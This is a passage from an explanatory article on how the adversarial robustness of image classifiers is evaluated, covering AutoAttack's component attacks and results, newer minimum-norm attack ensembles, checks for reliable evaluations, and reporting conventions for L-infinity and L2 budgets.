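| Square Attack | 1 run of 5,000 queries | 17 of 49 | 70 points |

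Three of the four components failed badly on at least one model, but they never all failed on the same one. Combining them also helps when they succeed on different images. On a CIFAR-10 defence by Wang and Zhang, the best single component reduced robust accuracy to 31.19%, while all four together reduced it to 29.35%.

AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original evaluation on 48 of the 49 models. The reduction was more than 10 points on 13 models and more than 30 points on eight. On the remaining model, AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of a published result that had taken 180 restarts of 200 steps.

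Targeted Auto-PGD, which takes normalized steps, was usually almost as strong alone as the full four-attack ensemble. On the 25 CIFAR-10 models with an L-infinity budget of 8/255, adding the other three attacks lowered robust accuracy by a median of only 0.03 points, although the largest drop was 4.26 points. On all six L2 models, targeted Auto-PGD alone gave the same robust accuracy as the full ensemble.

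Croce and Hein describe AutoAttack as a minimal test for new defences and say that it isn't the ultimate attack. Most models have no proven lower bound on robust accuracy to compare with its results. For one MNIST model that has one, AutoAttack measured a robust accuracy of 93.96%, and the proven lower bound is 93.32%, so the attack overestimated the true value by at most 0.64 percentage points.

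### AutoAttack in 2025 and 2026

AutoAttack remains the usual reference point. Yu and colleagues compared their new loss with AutoAttack's published results in 2025, and Scionis and colleagues called it the de facto standard in July 2026. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (September 2026) describes it as the standard tool of RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust models.

Scionis and colleagues nevertheless want to replace AutoAttack. They object that it tests one budget at a time, gives no indication of how many adversarial examples it misses, and can't be adjusted to the available computing power. They built ensembles of minimum-norm attacks, choosing the attacks on 17 models and testing the ensembles on another 13. At AutoAttack's usual L2 budgets, their largest ensemble lowered robust accuracy by an average of 1.5 points more than AutoAttack did. Under L-infinity,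 AutoAttack lowered it by 0.2 points more than the ensemble.

The L2 advantage was measured on 13 test models, none of which had been trained specifically for L2 robustness. Four of the 17 models used to choose the components had been, and on those the largest ensemble and AutoAttack were within 0.1 points of each other. The biggest gap among the test models was on an ImageNet model trained for L-infinity robustness, where AutoAttack left 20.3% accuracy and the largest ensemble left 15.5%. AutoAttack used an average of about 2,200 queries there, compared with the ensemble's 12,000, but even the smallest ensemble, with 4,000 queries, left only 16.8%. On a CIFAR-10 model, the smallest ensemble left 70.2%, compared with AutoAttack's 70.9%, and used about 3,000 fewer queries.

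Scionis and colleagues adapted Auto-PGD to search for the smallest perturbation, keeping its normalized steps. Their procedure for selecting ensembles allocated this attack 7,500 of the 12,000 queries under L-infinity but 2,900 under L2, where two other gradient-based attacks received the rest. The procedure favors attacks that complement one another, so these shares don't measure individual strength, but they suggest that L2-normalized steps left more adversarial examples for other attacks to find than sign steps did under L-infinity.

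Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that their ensembles contain only gradient-based attacks and so can't faithfully evaluate defences that mask gradients. The ensembles have no counterpart to AutoAttack's gradient-free Square Attack, which determined the result for the k-winners-take-all defence.

### What to check in an evaluation

An evaluation should show that robust accuracy stops falling as the attack gets more steps and restarts. Short attacks can noticeably overestimate robustness. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba, 2024) reports that an adversarially trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet kept 39.98% accuracy under ten-step PGD but 34.96% under AutoAttack. A plateau isn't enough by itself, because accuracy also levels off under PGD with a poor step size. The evaluator should therefore vary the step size too, or use an attack that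 adjusts it.

An evaluation should run the attack with several losses. The model by Pang and colleagues would have appeared almost perfectly robust if attacked with only cross-entropy. At least one loss should be insensitive to the scale of the logits, and some runs should target particular classes.

With an L-infinity budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey, so no model can do better than guess. If robust accuracy stays high at budgets this large, the attack is failing. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues ran 100-step PGD at budgets from 0 to 32/255 and found that accuracy fell smoothly towards zero.

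True robust accuracy cannot rise with the perturbation budget, because a larger budget allows every perturbation that a smaller one does. If measured accuracy rises, the attack has missed adversarial examples at the larger budget. Teymourian and colleagues found such a rise in a model with catastrophic overfitting, whose accuracy under the fast gradient sign method dropped sharply at a budget of 2/255 but was unexpectedly high at 6/255.

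A gradient-free attack such as Square Attack should do no better than the gradient-based attacks. If it does much better, the gradients are unreliable, and the evaluator should give the gradient-free attack more queries, as Croce and Hein did with k-winners-take-all.

An evaluator designs an adaptive attack around a particular defence, assuming that a real attacker would know how the defence works. For defences that make random choices, Croce and Hein changed Auto-PGD to average 20 gradients at the same point before each step. With this change, AutoAttack lowered the robust accuracy of one such defence on CIFAR-10 from a reported 52.8% to 26.3%.

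A better update rule can't fix some mistakes in evaluating defences that use a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to clean each image before classifying it. *Auto-ART* cites work by Kassis and colleagues, who found that evaluations had overstated the robustness of these defences by cleaning each image only once and by computing flawed gradients through the cleaning process.

### How papers report the two norms

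Papers usually name the attack, the norm and the budget but not the update formula, so a reader has to know that "PGD" or "AutoAttack" means sign steps under L-infinity and usually L2-normalized steps under L2. *NERO-Net* (Valentim, Antunes and Lourenço, 2026) writes out the single sign step for L-infinity and explains that the L2 version follows the normalized gradient and projects onto the L2 ball.

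The usual budgets are 8/255 under L-infinity and 0.5 under L2 for CIFAR-10, and 4/255 and 3.0 for ImageNet. Which model appears more robust can depend on the norm, as Scionis and colleagues show with two ResNet-18 models from the same research group. Under AutoAttack, the model trained for L-infinity robustness kept 57.6% accuracy at the L-infinity budget and 65.7% at the L2 budget, while the one trained for L2 robustness kept 44.1% and 77.1%.

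Model rankings also depend on the budget. When Scionis and colleagues reran AutoAttack at a range of L2 budgets, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places in the ranking. A curve of robust accuracy against budget shows such changes, which a result at a single budget cannot show. For L-infinity, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues report AutoAttack results at 1/255, 2/255 and 4/255, and use 100-step PGD, which needs less compute, for the full curve.

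Some researchers use weaker attacks to save computation. Valentim and colleagues had to test many candidate networks in an evolutionary search, so they estimated robustness with the single-step fast gradient sign method. They acknowledge that these estimates may be optimistic, and add that stronger attacks would probably have brought every candidate's accuracy close to zero. Their best network kept 47% accuracy under this attack after further ordinary training, and about 40% under AutoAttack after adversarial training. Because the training also differed, the seven-point difference doesn't measure how much stronger AutoAttack is.

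The denominator used to calculate accuracy can also differ. During their search, Valentim and colleagues calculate adversarial accuracy only over the images that the network classified correctly before the attack, whereas robust accuracy usually counts all test images. For a network with 87% ordinary accuracy, an adversarial accuracy of 33% by their definition corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 29%.

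Other evaluations shorten AutoAttack or run it on fewer images. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) omits FAB, cuts the steps from 100 to 40 and uses 2,500 of the 10,000 CIFAR test images. It applies the same settings to every model, so comparisons between those models are fair, but its figures aren't directly comparable with RobustBench's. That sample size also gives a standard error of about one percentage point when robust accuracy is near 50%. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) uses the full ensemble at several L-infinity budgets, but on only 1,024 images per model, which raises the standard error to about 1.6 points.
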